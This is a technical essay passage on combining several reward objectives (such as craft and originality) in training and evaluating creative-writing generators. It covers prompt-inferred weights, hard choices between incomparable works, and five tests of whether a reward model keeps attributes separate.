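Small differences in default weights can change which work is returned. With equal weights, the revised sonnet (A+) beats the free verse (B) by 3.6 to 3.5. If the developer gives craft a weight of .45 instead, B wins by 3.65 to 3.46. Every user who keeps the default then gets free verse, without knowing that the scores were close. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, call such decisions political, because the people affected have different interests and unequal power over the result.

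Letting users set the weights at least makes the priorities visible, and it is easy to offer with models that take weights as an input. But people's stated priorities don't predict their later choices well, and users who set a slider don't see the poem they would have got at another setting.

### Weights inferred from the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to predict the weights from the prompt, so that users don't have to supply them. The training data are pairs of answers in which one answer won. Several reward models score the winner, and the method turns their scores r₁ to r_K into target weights:

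w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + … + exp(r_K / τ))

A smaller τ puts more of the weight on the highest score. The idea is that an answer wins because it balances the objectives well, so its scores show which objectives mattered for that prompt. The generator then trains on the weighted sum, with new weights for each prompt.

The formula ignores the losing answer, so its weights can be badly wrong. Suppose a sonnet scoring 5 for craft and 2 for originality beats one scoring 5 and 1. The two differ only in originality, but with τ = 1 the target gives craft 95% of the weight. The target also depends on each reward model's zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not determine. Adding 3 to every originality score leaves all originality comparisons unchanged, but it moves the winning sonnet's target from 95% craft and 5% originality to 50% each.

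The method still did well on general chat. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and GPT-4o judged the results.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 39.8% | 55.3% | 7.81 |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 44.8% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Four rewards, predicted weights | 50.4% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

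Equal weights did worse than a single reward model on two of the three tests, so the 19-point gain on Arena-Hard is partly due to a weak baseline. None of the tests measures creative writing separately.

Liu and colleagues also present a theorem meant to show that predicted weights beat fixed ones. As printed, it gives only a lower bound on how far each method falls short of the best policy, and a lower bound can't show that a shortfall is small. The theorem also assumes that every prompt has one optimal set of weights, which is the point in dispute for an open request like "a poem about the sea".

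A later method from an overlapping team casts doubt on the targets themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, update the weight network and the generator in turn:

1. The network reads a prompt and produces weights, which a further layer adds to the generator's internal state just before it chooses each word.
2. The generator writes answers, reward models score them, and the method keeps the top 70%.
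3. The generator learns to imitate the answers it kept, with the weight network frozen.
4. The weight network then adjusts so that its weights make those answers more likely, with a mild pull towards the same kind of target that Preference Orchestrator uses.

When the team took the weights directly from the normalised reward scores instead, the results were worse than with random weights. This suggests that a winner's scores are a weak sign of what mattered, though it doesn't directly test Preference Orchestrator, which learns to predict such weights from the prompt. The full method's trade-off curves for chat mostly lay outside those of competing methods. On one pair of summary rewards, it only matched Rame and colleagues' method of averaging parameters.

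Step 4 could cause trouble in creative work because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it favours weights that are easy for the current generator to use. If the generator already writes sonnets more fluently than free verse, the network may learn to put more weight on the qualities of sonnets, and the user would see only a well-made sonnet.

### Leaving it to chance or to the reader

Picking at random avoids ranking the sonnet against the free verse, but someone must still decide what to draw from. If 14 of 16 drafts are sonnets, two are free verse, and none dominates another, drawing uniformly from the drafts returns a sonnet seven times in eight. Drawing the form first and then a poem within it would give each form the same chance, but it would also treat the two forms as equally deserving.

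A random pick from the front can also be a poor work. With many attributes, few drafts are dominated, so the pick is nearly random among everything the model wrote. Even with two attributes, the front can contain both a poem that scores (1, 2) on craft and originality and one that scores (5, 1.9). A developer would first have to remove poems that are clearly worse but not dominated, which takes some judgment about how to weigh craft against originality.

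If the system shows several works, the user can read them and make the final choice. The system still has to select which works to show, and ranking them by a single score is a poor way to do that. With equal weights, A+ comes first and A ties with B for second, so a tie-break could leave the user with two versions of one sonnet. It would be better to start with A+ and then add a strong poem with a different merit, which here is B. Short labels, such as "strict form" and "looser, with a stranger idea", would also help the user see how the poems differ.

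How the system uses the user's answer afterwards matters as much. If it records "B beat A+" and trains on that as an ordinary preference, the next reward model will score B as the better poem. The system could instead record that this user picked B today from two poems it had left unranked.

### Whether every choice implies a score

There is an old argument that none of these methods changes anything fundamental. A system that always returns a poem, and chooses consistently, behaves as if it were maximising a single score, so its separate attributes would only be intermediate steps in computing that score.

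In reinforcement learning, the general form of this idea is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

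- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is preferred or the chooser is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
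- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The last axiom lets the reward depend only on the latest step. The first four axioms are enough for a score given once to a finished poem, by a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

Ordinary goals can break these axioms. Suppose an editor wants the highest average craft in a magazine whose average originality is at least 3. The free verse at (2, 5) qualifies and the sonnet at (5, 2) doesn't, so the editor prefers an issue of free verse to an issue of sonnets. If half of each issue is then replaced with free verse, the issue that is still half sonnets averages (3.5, 3.5), so it qualifies and has better craft than the all-free-verse issue. The editor's preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling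 and colleagues give a similar example to show that maximising one reward under a constraint on another can't always be reduced to maximising a single reward.

For the sonnet and the free verse, though, the axiom that matters is completeness. Bowling and colleagues point out that indifference satisfies this axiom but having no preference does not. David Abel, who worked on that proof, later observed with Ho and Harutyunyan in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a reward can encode only goals that rule out incomparable values. They advise researchers to know what a reward leaves out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, without calling for rewards to be abandoned.

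The theorem assumes that the chooser has a complete ranking, so it doesn't show that every sensible chooser has one. A system's choice doesn't reveal such a ranking either, though a defender of the single score could argue that it does when the system must return something. The system can return A instead of B without ranking A higher, just as someone who grabs one of two good novels on the way to the airport needn't think it the better book.

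The three poems show a case where the systems behave differently. A system that applies equal weights always returns A+ over B. One that picks at random between unranked poems always returns A+ over A, but returns each of them over B only half the time. This is the small-improvement pattern again, which no single set of scores can produce.

The defender's best reply is that such a system can leave the user with a worse poem after a series of replacements. If a user has A+, the system may offer B as a replacement, since neither is better, and later offer A as a replacement for B for the same reason. The user ends up with A, which everyone agrees is worse than A+. This is a danger in a long chat with many revisions, but the system can avoid it by never returning a poem that is worse than one it has already offered. To do this, it needs a memory of the conversation, but it still doesn't have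 to rank A+ against B.

### Recognising a hard choice

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, a hard choice is one between incomparable options (Wang's word is "incommensurable"). Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices (an identification problem) and couldn't settle them even if they did (a resolution problem).

The identification problem affects both standard ways of handling several objectives. A weighted sum never identifies a choice as hard. Pareto methods can't separate hard choices from easy choices and exact ties, because in all three neither work may dominate the other. With the sonnet and the free verse, A+ dominates A and both are unranked against B, as expected in a hard choice. But A+ and B would also be unranked for a reader who values a point of craft exactly as much as a point of originality, even though A+ is better than B for that reader.

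Wang argues that this makes training on people's preferences unreliable in hard cases. It also undermines the obvious remedy of involving a person, because a system that can't recognise hard choices can't pick out the ones to refer to a person. In many settings, referring every choice would defeat the purpose of handing over the decision. Wang accepts that the argument applies less directly to language models. A chatbot can write that two poems are good in different ways, whatever reward its developer used to train it, although such a sentence is weak evidence that the model compared them.

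As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble of evaluators that weigh the objectives differently, with their disagreement marking a hard choice. The proposal is conceptual and untested, but it is easy to try on the poems. Here are the scores from three evaluators that weight craft differently.

| Weight on craft | A, the sonnet | A+, revised | B, free verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 2.90 | 3.04 | 4.10 |
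| .5 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.50 |
| .7 | 4.10 | 4.16 | 2.90 |

All three evaluators prefer A+ to A. They disagree about whether A or B is better, and the small improvement in A+ doesn't resolve that disagreement. A large enough improvement does, since all three prefer a sonnet at (5, 3.8) to B. They also all prefer the poem at (5, 1.9) to the one at (1, 2), a pair that dominance can't rank. However, the ensemble has to require unanimity, because A+ would beat B two to one by majority vote.

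The developer doesn't have to choose a single exchange rate between craft and originality, but must still decide which rates are reasonable, and so how far the evaluators' weights should differ. If the weights ran only from .49 to .51, the evaluators would disagree about A and B but all prefer A+ to B, so the small improvement would decide the choice. The range also determines how many pairs go unranked. For random pairs of poems with two independent, normally distributed attributes of equal spread, weights from .3 to .7 leave about 24% of pairs unranked, weights from .45 to .55 leave about 6%, and dominance leaves 50%.

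Learned evaluators can also disagree because one of them is wrong. An ensemble would report a hard choice in that case too, so its evaluators need checking against readers' judgments before anyone relies on their disagreements.

Once a system has identified a hard choice, it can ask someone, pick at random or try to resolve it. On Wang's account, people resolve hard choices by deliberating and changing what they aim for, but no known technique lets an AI agent do the same. Wang also sees drawbacks to giving an agent this ability, because revising its own objectives would be a kind of autonomy. A writing program might adopt strict form as an objective, for example, and write accordingly from then on. Some users would enjoy its consistent taste, but its developer would have lost control of its objectives.

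### Stopping to ask

Ruth Chang, the philosopher behind the idea of parity, wants the machine to stop and hand hard choices to a person. *Human in the Loop!* holds that the options in a hard choice are comparable but on a par. Chang thinks the relation between options never permits a coin toss when they are on a par, though it always does when they are truly incomparable, the chooser is uncertain, or the standard is vague.

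*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's report of a talk Chang gave in February 2025, says that when no option is best, people either commit to one or drift into it. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of the option, which creates a new reason to choose it. A machine can predict a person's commitment but can't make it for them. If Chang is right, even a perfect model of a reader's taste couldn't replace the reader here, because the reader's choice would partly create the fact the model was meant to predict.

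Chang and Wang agree that current designs miss hard choices but differ over the remedy. Chang's proposal depends on parity being a real fourth relation and on people having a power that machines lack in principle. Wang needs only the weaker claim that some options are neither ranked nor tied. Wang also doubts that a person can always be available. For Wang, an agent's inability to resolve hard choices is a fact about present designs, and developers could have reasons to change it or keep it.

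Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, raises the objection that if machines go wrong only in hard cases, most of their decisions will be fine. Chang compares the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child has a life someone else chose. The comparison suits a novelist choosing a narrator's voice with an AI system's help, since that choice shapes the book and perhaps the writer, but it is much less convincing for someone who needs eight lines for a birthday card.

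### When the user wants one poem

Most people who ask for a poem don't want to answer questions first. Cherwell reports that Chang accepts the fix will be expensive, and part of the burden would fall on users. If a system stopped to ask the user whenever different weights between .3 and .7 led to different choices, it would stop for about a quarter of random pairs. It would probably stop more often for the best few drafts, which tend to be close in quality but have different strengths.

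Chang's ban on coin tosses applies to reasons that come from how the options compare, not to outside reasons such as saving time. For the birthday card, saving time may well be decisive. In that case, the system could pick a poem at random or use a default without asking the user, and this would not imply that the poem it returned was better.

The effort of answering a question also depends on the length of the work and on when the question is asked. A user can read two sonnets in a minute, so the system can easily show both. Two novels take days to read, and short extracts hide qualities such as plot, so it makes more sense to ask before writing. People can quickly answer "Should this follow a strict form or take more risks?", but they are choosing between descriptions and may feel differently once they see the poems.

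For short pieces, a system could return a sonnet and add a line saying that it also has a free-verse version with a stranger central idea. Users who don't care lose a second reading the line, and the rest can see that the system made a choice and ask for the other version. If users don't respond, the system shouldn't treat that as evidence that they prefer the sonnet.

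## Testing whether a reward still separates genres and attributes

A system can have a column for craft, a field for genre and a slider for the user, and still behave as if it had one scale. Five tests on the finished system can show where this happens, using a few hundred works and some readers. Four examine the reward's scores, and the fifth, the steering test, examines what the generator writes.

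### Effective number of dimensions

For this test, the reward scores every work on every attribute, and the developer calculates how the attribute scores correlate. The eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The effective number of dimensions, also called the participation ratio, is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_m)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_m²)

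If the m attributes are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and D is m. If they are perfectly correlated, D is 1. For five attributes with pairwise correlations of .8, the eigenvalues are 4.2 and four values of .2, so D is 25 / 17.8, or about 1.4. The denominator also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix, so a spreadsheet can compute D without the eigenvalues.

Sha and Zhao (2026) applied this ratio to AI benchmarks in *BenchScope*. The six scores on a public leaderboard of 4,576 language models had an effective number of 1.7 overall, and about 1.5 to 2.2 across seven groups of models. The result depends on what is being scored, so a developer comparing two rewards should apply both to the same works. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) similarly compares survey answers from people and two language models on the same 12,442 respondents.

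People rating literary texts can distinguish several attributes. In *CLIN*, five people rated 200 short Persian texts on six attributes, and nine of the fifteen correlations between attributes range from .25 to .58. If the other six correlations are similar, the effective number of attributes is about 3. Language models rating chat answers separated attributes much less well. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four models scored answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and most pairs of criteria correlated above .93. If every pair correlated at .93, the effective number would be 1.1.

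A low number can occur even when the reward still separates attributes, because good writers tend to be good at several things. In Sunkavalli's essay data, the raw correlations between a judge's sub-scores averaged between .48 and .79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of this correlation to real differences in ability, not to a halo effect. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that the qualities of a story depend on one another, since a character's psychology shapes the plot and the plot constrains the tone.

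The reward's scores should therefore be compared with ratings from people who each rated only one attribute of the same works. A reward with an effective number of 1.4 has lost little if the effective number for those ratings is 1.5, but if it is 3, the reward has merged attributes that readers can tell apart. It also helps to include works that are strong on some attributes and weak on others, such as polished pastiches and rough experiments.

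A high effective number can also be misleading, because noise looks like extra dimensions. If five columns all measure the same quality and half of each column's variation is independent error, the columns correlate at .5 and the effective number is 2.5. Sha and Zhao found a coding benchmark with an effective number of 29, but only eight or nine of its dimensions were stronger than chance would produce. A developer can correct for noise by collecting each rating twice and estimating how strongly the attributes would correlate without the error.

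A reward may score five truly independent attributes and still add the scores into one number before training. The effective number of attributes is a property of the score columns and doesn't show how the system uses them.

### Changing the condition

A conditional reward should sometimes rank two works differently when the genre, style or reader changes. To test this, a developer has people compare the same pairs under two conditions, for example as sonnets and as free verse, then scores the pairs with the reward under both conditions and counts the pairs whose order reverses. Only the order within each condition matters, so an offset that raises every score for one genre has no effect.

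The reward must reverse its preference on the same pairs that people do, so matching the number of reversals isn't enough. Suppose people reverse 60 of 200 pairs when the condition changes, and the reward also reverses 60. If the two sets share 18 pairs, that is the overlap expected by chance (60 × 60 / 200). People also contradict themselves, so some of them should judge the same pair twice under the same condition. The condition explains only the reversals beyond the rate found in these repeat judgments.

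*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a version of this test for readers' preferences. The test swaps the winners and losers in some of a reader's past choices, leaves the two new answers unchanged, and counts how often the reward model's prediction flips. It includes only cases where the original prediction was correct and the dataset's rules imply the opposite preference after the swap. Poems have no such rules, so people have to decide when the preference should reverse.

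A reward is sometimes right to ignore a condition. Changing the reader's name shouldn't reorder two poems, and some poems are better than others in any genre. If people rank a pair the same way under both conditions, the reward should too. A useful control in *RMGAP* (2026) checks whether reward models rank four responses the same way when the prompt expresses the same preference in different words. Rewording can affect simulated readers too: one of six preference reversals disappeared when Shen and colleagues reworded the descriptions of theirs.

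If a reward keeps attribute scores fixed and changes only the weights, and no weight is negative, it can never reverse a pair in which one work scores at least as high as the other on every attribute. Testing such a reward therefore requires pairs in which each work scores higher on some attribute. The sonnet (A) and the free verse (B) are suitable because the weights decide which one scores higher overall. Guo and colleagues' requested-style test covers half of this procedure, since it uses only the unusual prompt.

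### Making a small improvement

This test needs two works on which readers split about evenly, and a slight revision of one that nearly everyone prefers to the original. Readers compare A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add up:

log-odds(A+ over B) = log-odds(A+ over A) + log-odds(A over B)

If readers pick A+ over B much less often than this sum predicts, their choices show the small-improvement pattern, which no set of scalar scores can fit.

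A scalar reward always gives this result, because any increase in the score breaks an exact tie. The test is still useful for checking whether readers behave differently. The same readers should make all three comparisons, with "neither is better" and "equally good" as separate options. Otherwise, two groups with opposite but definite tastes could produce the same pattern.

For a system that can leave works unranked, a developer can increase the improvement in steps and record when the system first ranks the revised work higher. For example, the ensemble with craft weights of .3, .5 and .7 ranks the sonnet above the free verse only once the sonnet's originality passes about 3.7. If readers prefer the sonnet once its originality reaches 3, the range of weights is too wide. The test also needs some easy choices, because a system that never ranks anything would otherwise pass.

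The nearest published evidence concerns logic more than taste. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of preferences that did not settle the question. The models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even after the researchers removed irrelevant information and rewrote the lists in ordinary language. A developer therefore can't assume that a language model judge will use an "undecided" option just because the prompt offers one.

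### Editing one attribute

To test whether a reward confuses two attributes, an editor changes one of them in a set of works, and the reward scores both versions. Dividing each change in score by that score's standard deviation across works makes the changes comparable. Suppose the editor breaks the metre of 50 sonnets, and the reward's craft score falls by 1 standard deviation and its originality score by 0.7. If readers' originality ratings fall by only 0.1, most of the drop in the reward's originality score is due to the weaker craft.

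Human ratings are necessary here because it may be impossible to edit one attribute without changing others. Breaking a poem's metre can change its tone, and a good reward should reflect that change in tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edit as one that changes a single attribute and whatever that attribute affects, and treats rewrites by language models as approximations of this ideal.

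Rewriting a text to change one attribute often changes something else. *RATE* (2024) shows this by having a language model change an attribute and then change it back. If the first rewrite had changed only that attribute, the second would have restored the original rewards, but the rewards shifted. Comparing the once-rewritten text with the twice-rewritten one is fairer than comparing it with the original, because a language model has rewritten both.

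*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) provides a second control by also having evaluators score texts on an empty criterion and on one that contained only the word "Aspect". If an edit changes the "originality" score no more than it changes the "Aspect" score, the "originality" score probably reflects a general impression of the text.

Developers can also look for unedited works that people rate low on one attribute. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) found 81 cases in which people gave an image 3 or less on an unusual attribute such as "tactile satisfaction". Q-Align, which scores an image's overall quality, gave 4 or more in 44.4% of these cases. The paper's own scorer, which looks for evidence of each attribute separately, gave 4 or more in 8.6%. This test shows how often an image's general appeal outweighs a specific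 weakness in its score, but not which feature of the image caused the high score.

### Steering the generator

The last test checks whether readers would notice the trade-off the user requested. The generator writes a poem for each of 50 prompts at each of two settings, one favouring craft and one favouring originality. One group of readers who don't know the settings picks the more original poem in each pair, and another group picks the better-made one. If the setting made no difference, the poems from the originality setting would win about half the originality comparisons and would be unlikely to win 33 or more of the 50.

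*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) separates two kinds of error: moving the wrong distance along the requested attribute, and changing attributes that the user didn't ask to change. These side effects were severe in every model tested, and better prompts helped only a little. The paper also compares requests that move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction with requests that move them in opposite directions. The opposite-direction requests are more informative, because a generator that moves both attributes along one scale could satisfy the same-direction requests by accident.

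Language models are poor substitutes for the human raters. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model judged human-written stories on 11 dimensions, and its rank correlation with people's ratings exceeded .30 only for elaboration. *CLIN* tested seven models as judges. Their average correlation with human ratings was about .40 for originality but .07 for attractiveness. For overall creativity, it was .34 on human-written texts and .20 on texts by a language model, the kind a steering test produces.

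### Looking inside the reward model

A developer who has the model's parameters can also look for attributes inside it. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench for this purpose. It covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and has no literary attributes. The method has three steps:

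1. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer, and the researchers take the list of numbers h from its last layer. An ordinary reward model multiplies h by a set of weights to get its score.
2. With the reward model frozen, they train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a label such as "basic" or "expert" from h.
3. They measure the probe's accuracy on about 1,000 answers that it hasn't seen.

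The best of the 16 models in the main results averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the benchmark, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. No reward model did well on every attribute.

Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look. For complexity, five of the 16 models scored exactly 90.9%, and none scored above 91.1%. This is probably because about 91% of the test answers belong to one class, so a probe can reach this score by always choosing that class. Averaging the accuracies for each class would be a better measure, because this strategy would then score only 50%.

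Huo and colleagues also found that a reward model's average probe accuracy predicted how well a generator trained on it would perform (a correlation of .89, compared with .34 for the older test RewardBench). But the ten reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on and in which of two base models they used. More data could have improved probe accuracy and the generators independently.

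A successful probe shows that information about an attribute is present in h, but the score may not use it. Suppose h consists of two numbers, craft and originality, and the reward is

r = 1 × craft + 0 × originality

A probe could predict originality perfectly from h even if originality has no effect on the reward. It can also succeed by using something correlated with the attribute, such as length. If a linear probe fails, the model may still store the information in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

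Huo and colleagues propose a second method that has the same problem. It groups the values of h by label and treats closeness to a group as a sign that the score relies on that attribute. In the two-number example, an original poem would be close to the "original" group even though its originality added nothing to its score. The distances still helped identify doubtful rewards. Discarding training samples far from every group raised the generator's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

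### From contributions to causes

To test whether the score uses an attribute, a developer has to change something inside the model and see whether the score changes. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides open-source software for this. It treats the final weights as a direction, w, so the reward is the dot product of w and the model's final hidden state, h, plus a constant. One tool finds the direction in which h shifts when a text becomes more formal, for example, and measures how closely that direction aligns with w. It then adds the direction to the model's internal state to see whether the score changes.

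In Skywork, a reward model that outputs a single score, adding each of six such directions changed the score linearly. Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that the model represents these concepts as directions. But the slope was between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment for all six concepts, which is roughly what multiplication by w alone would produce. The linearity may therefore be weak evidence of how the model recognises formality in a text.

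Nadaf calculated how much each of 64 internal components contributed to the score, then replaced each component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one. A component's contribution did not reliably predict how much replacing it changed the score. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −.26 in Skywork and −.03 in ArmoRM, the reward model that sets 19 attribute weights for each prompt. A late component can contribute a lot and still be replaceable if others carry the same information, while changing an early one affects everything after it. Nadaf tested only one pair of answers for each of three dimensions, so the averages are rough.

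By default, the software takes the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 attribute directions instead of applying the weights chosen for the prompt, which removes the feature that makes ArmoRM conditional. Suppose one attribute were craft, with a weight of .9 for a sonnet prompt and .1 for an experimental prompt. The default would give it a weight of 1/19 (about .05) for both, so it couldn't show that ArmoRM weights craft differently for the two prompts. Nadaf describes the average as an approximation for aggregate analyses and keeps the 19 directions available separately.

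The six concepts aligned much less closely with ArmoRM's default direction (.08 at most) than with Skywork's (.25 to .34), and Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't follow any single concept cleanly. But averaging 19 different directions could produce weak alignment on its own. To test for genre, a developer should combine the separate directions using each prompt's own weights, include ArmoRM's correction for verbosity, and compare the results across prompts.

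### The methods against the five tests

In the table, "maths" marks results that follow from a method's formula, "measured" marks published measurements, and "untested" marks anything that none of the papers discussed has measured. Most of the measurements come from images or chat, so they may not hold for poems and stories.

| Method | Effective dimensions | Condition change | Small improvement | One edited attribute | Steering |
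|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no condition | Maths: one | Maths: no reversals | Maths: breaks any tie | Measured on unedited images: 44% of those weak on an attribute score high | Maths: no setting to change |
| Score that depends on genre or style | Untested | Measured on images, under the unusual prompt only: results vary widely by model | Maths: breaks any tie within a genre | Untested | Measured on images with automated scores; untested with independent raters |
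| Score that depends on the reader | Untested | Test published for preferences defined by rules; untested against readers' own reversals | Maths: breaks any tie for each reader | Untested | Untested for requested trade-offs |
| Attribute scores with fixed weights | Measured on chat judges: about 1.1 of 5 | Maths: no reversals if the attribute scores ignore the condition | Maths: breaks any tie | Measured on unedited images: 9% with a scorer that checks each attribute | Maths: no setting without retraining |
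| Attribute scores with weights set by the prompt | Untested | Maths: with fixed attribute scores, reverses only pairs without dominance; untested against people | Maths: breaks any tie for a given prompt | Untested | Untested |
| Steerable generator trained on weighted sums | Depends on the rewards used | Maths: new weights reverse only pairs without dominance | Maths: breaks any tie at a given setting | Depends on the rewards used | Measured mostly with reward models; untested with independent raters |
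| Training only on dominance pairs | Maths: fewer dimensions leave more usable pairs | Maths: same pairs if the attribute scores ignore the condition | Maths: the rule leaves A+ and B unranked, but the trained generator still gives each a probability | Untested | Maths: no setting to change |
| Several evaluators that must agree | Untested | Untested | Maths: unranked until the improvement is large enough | Untested | Untested |
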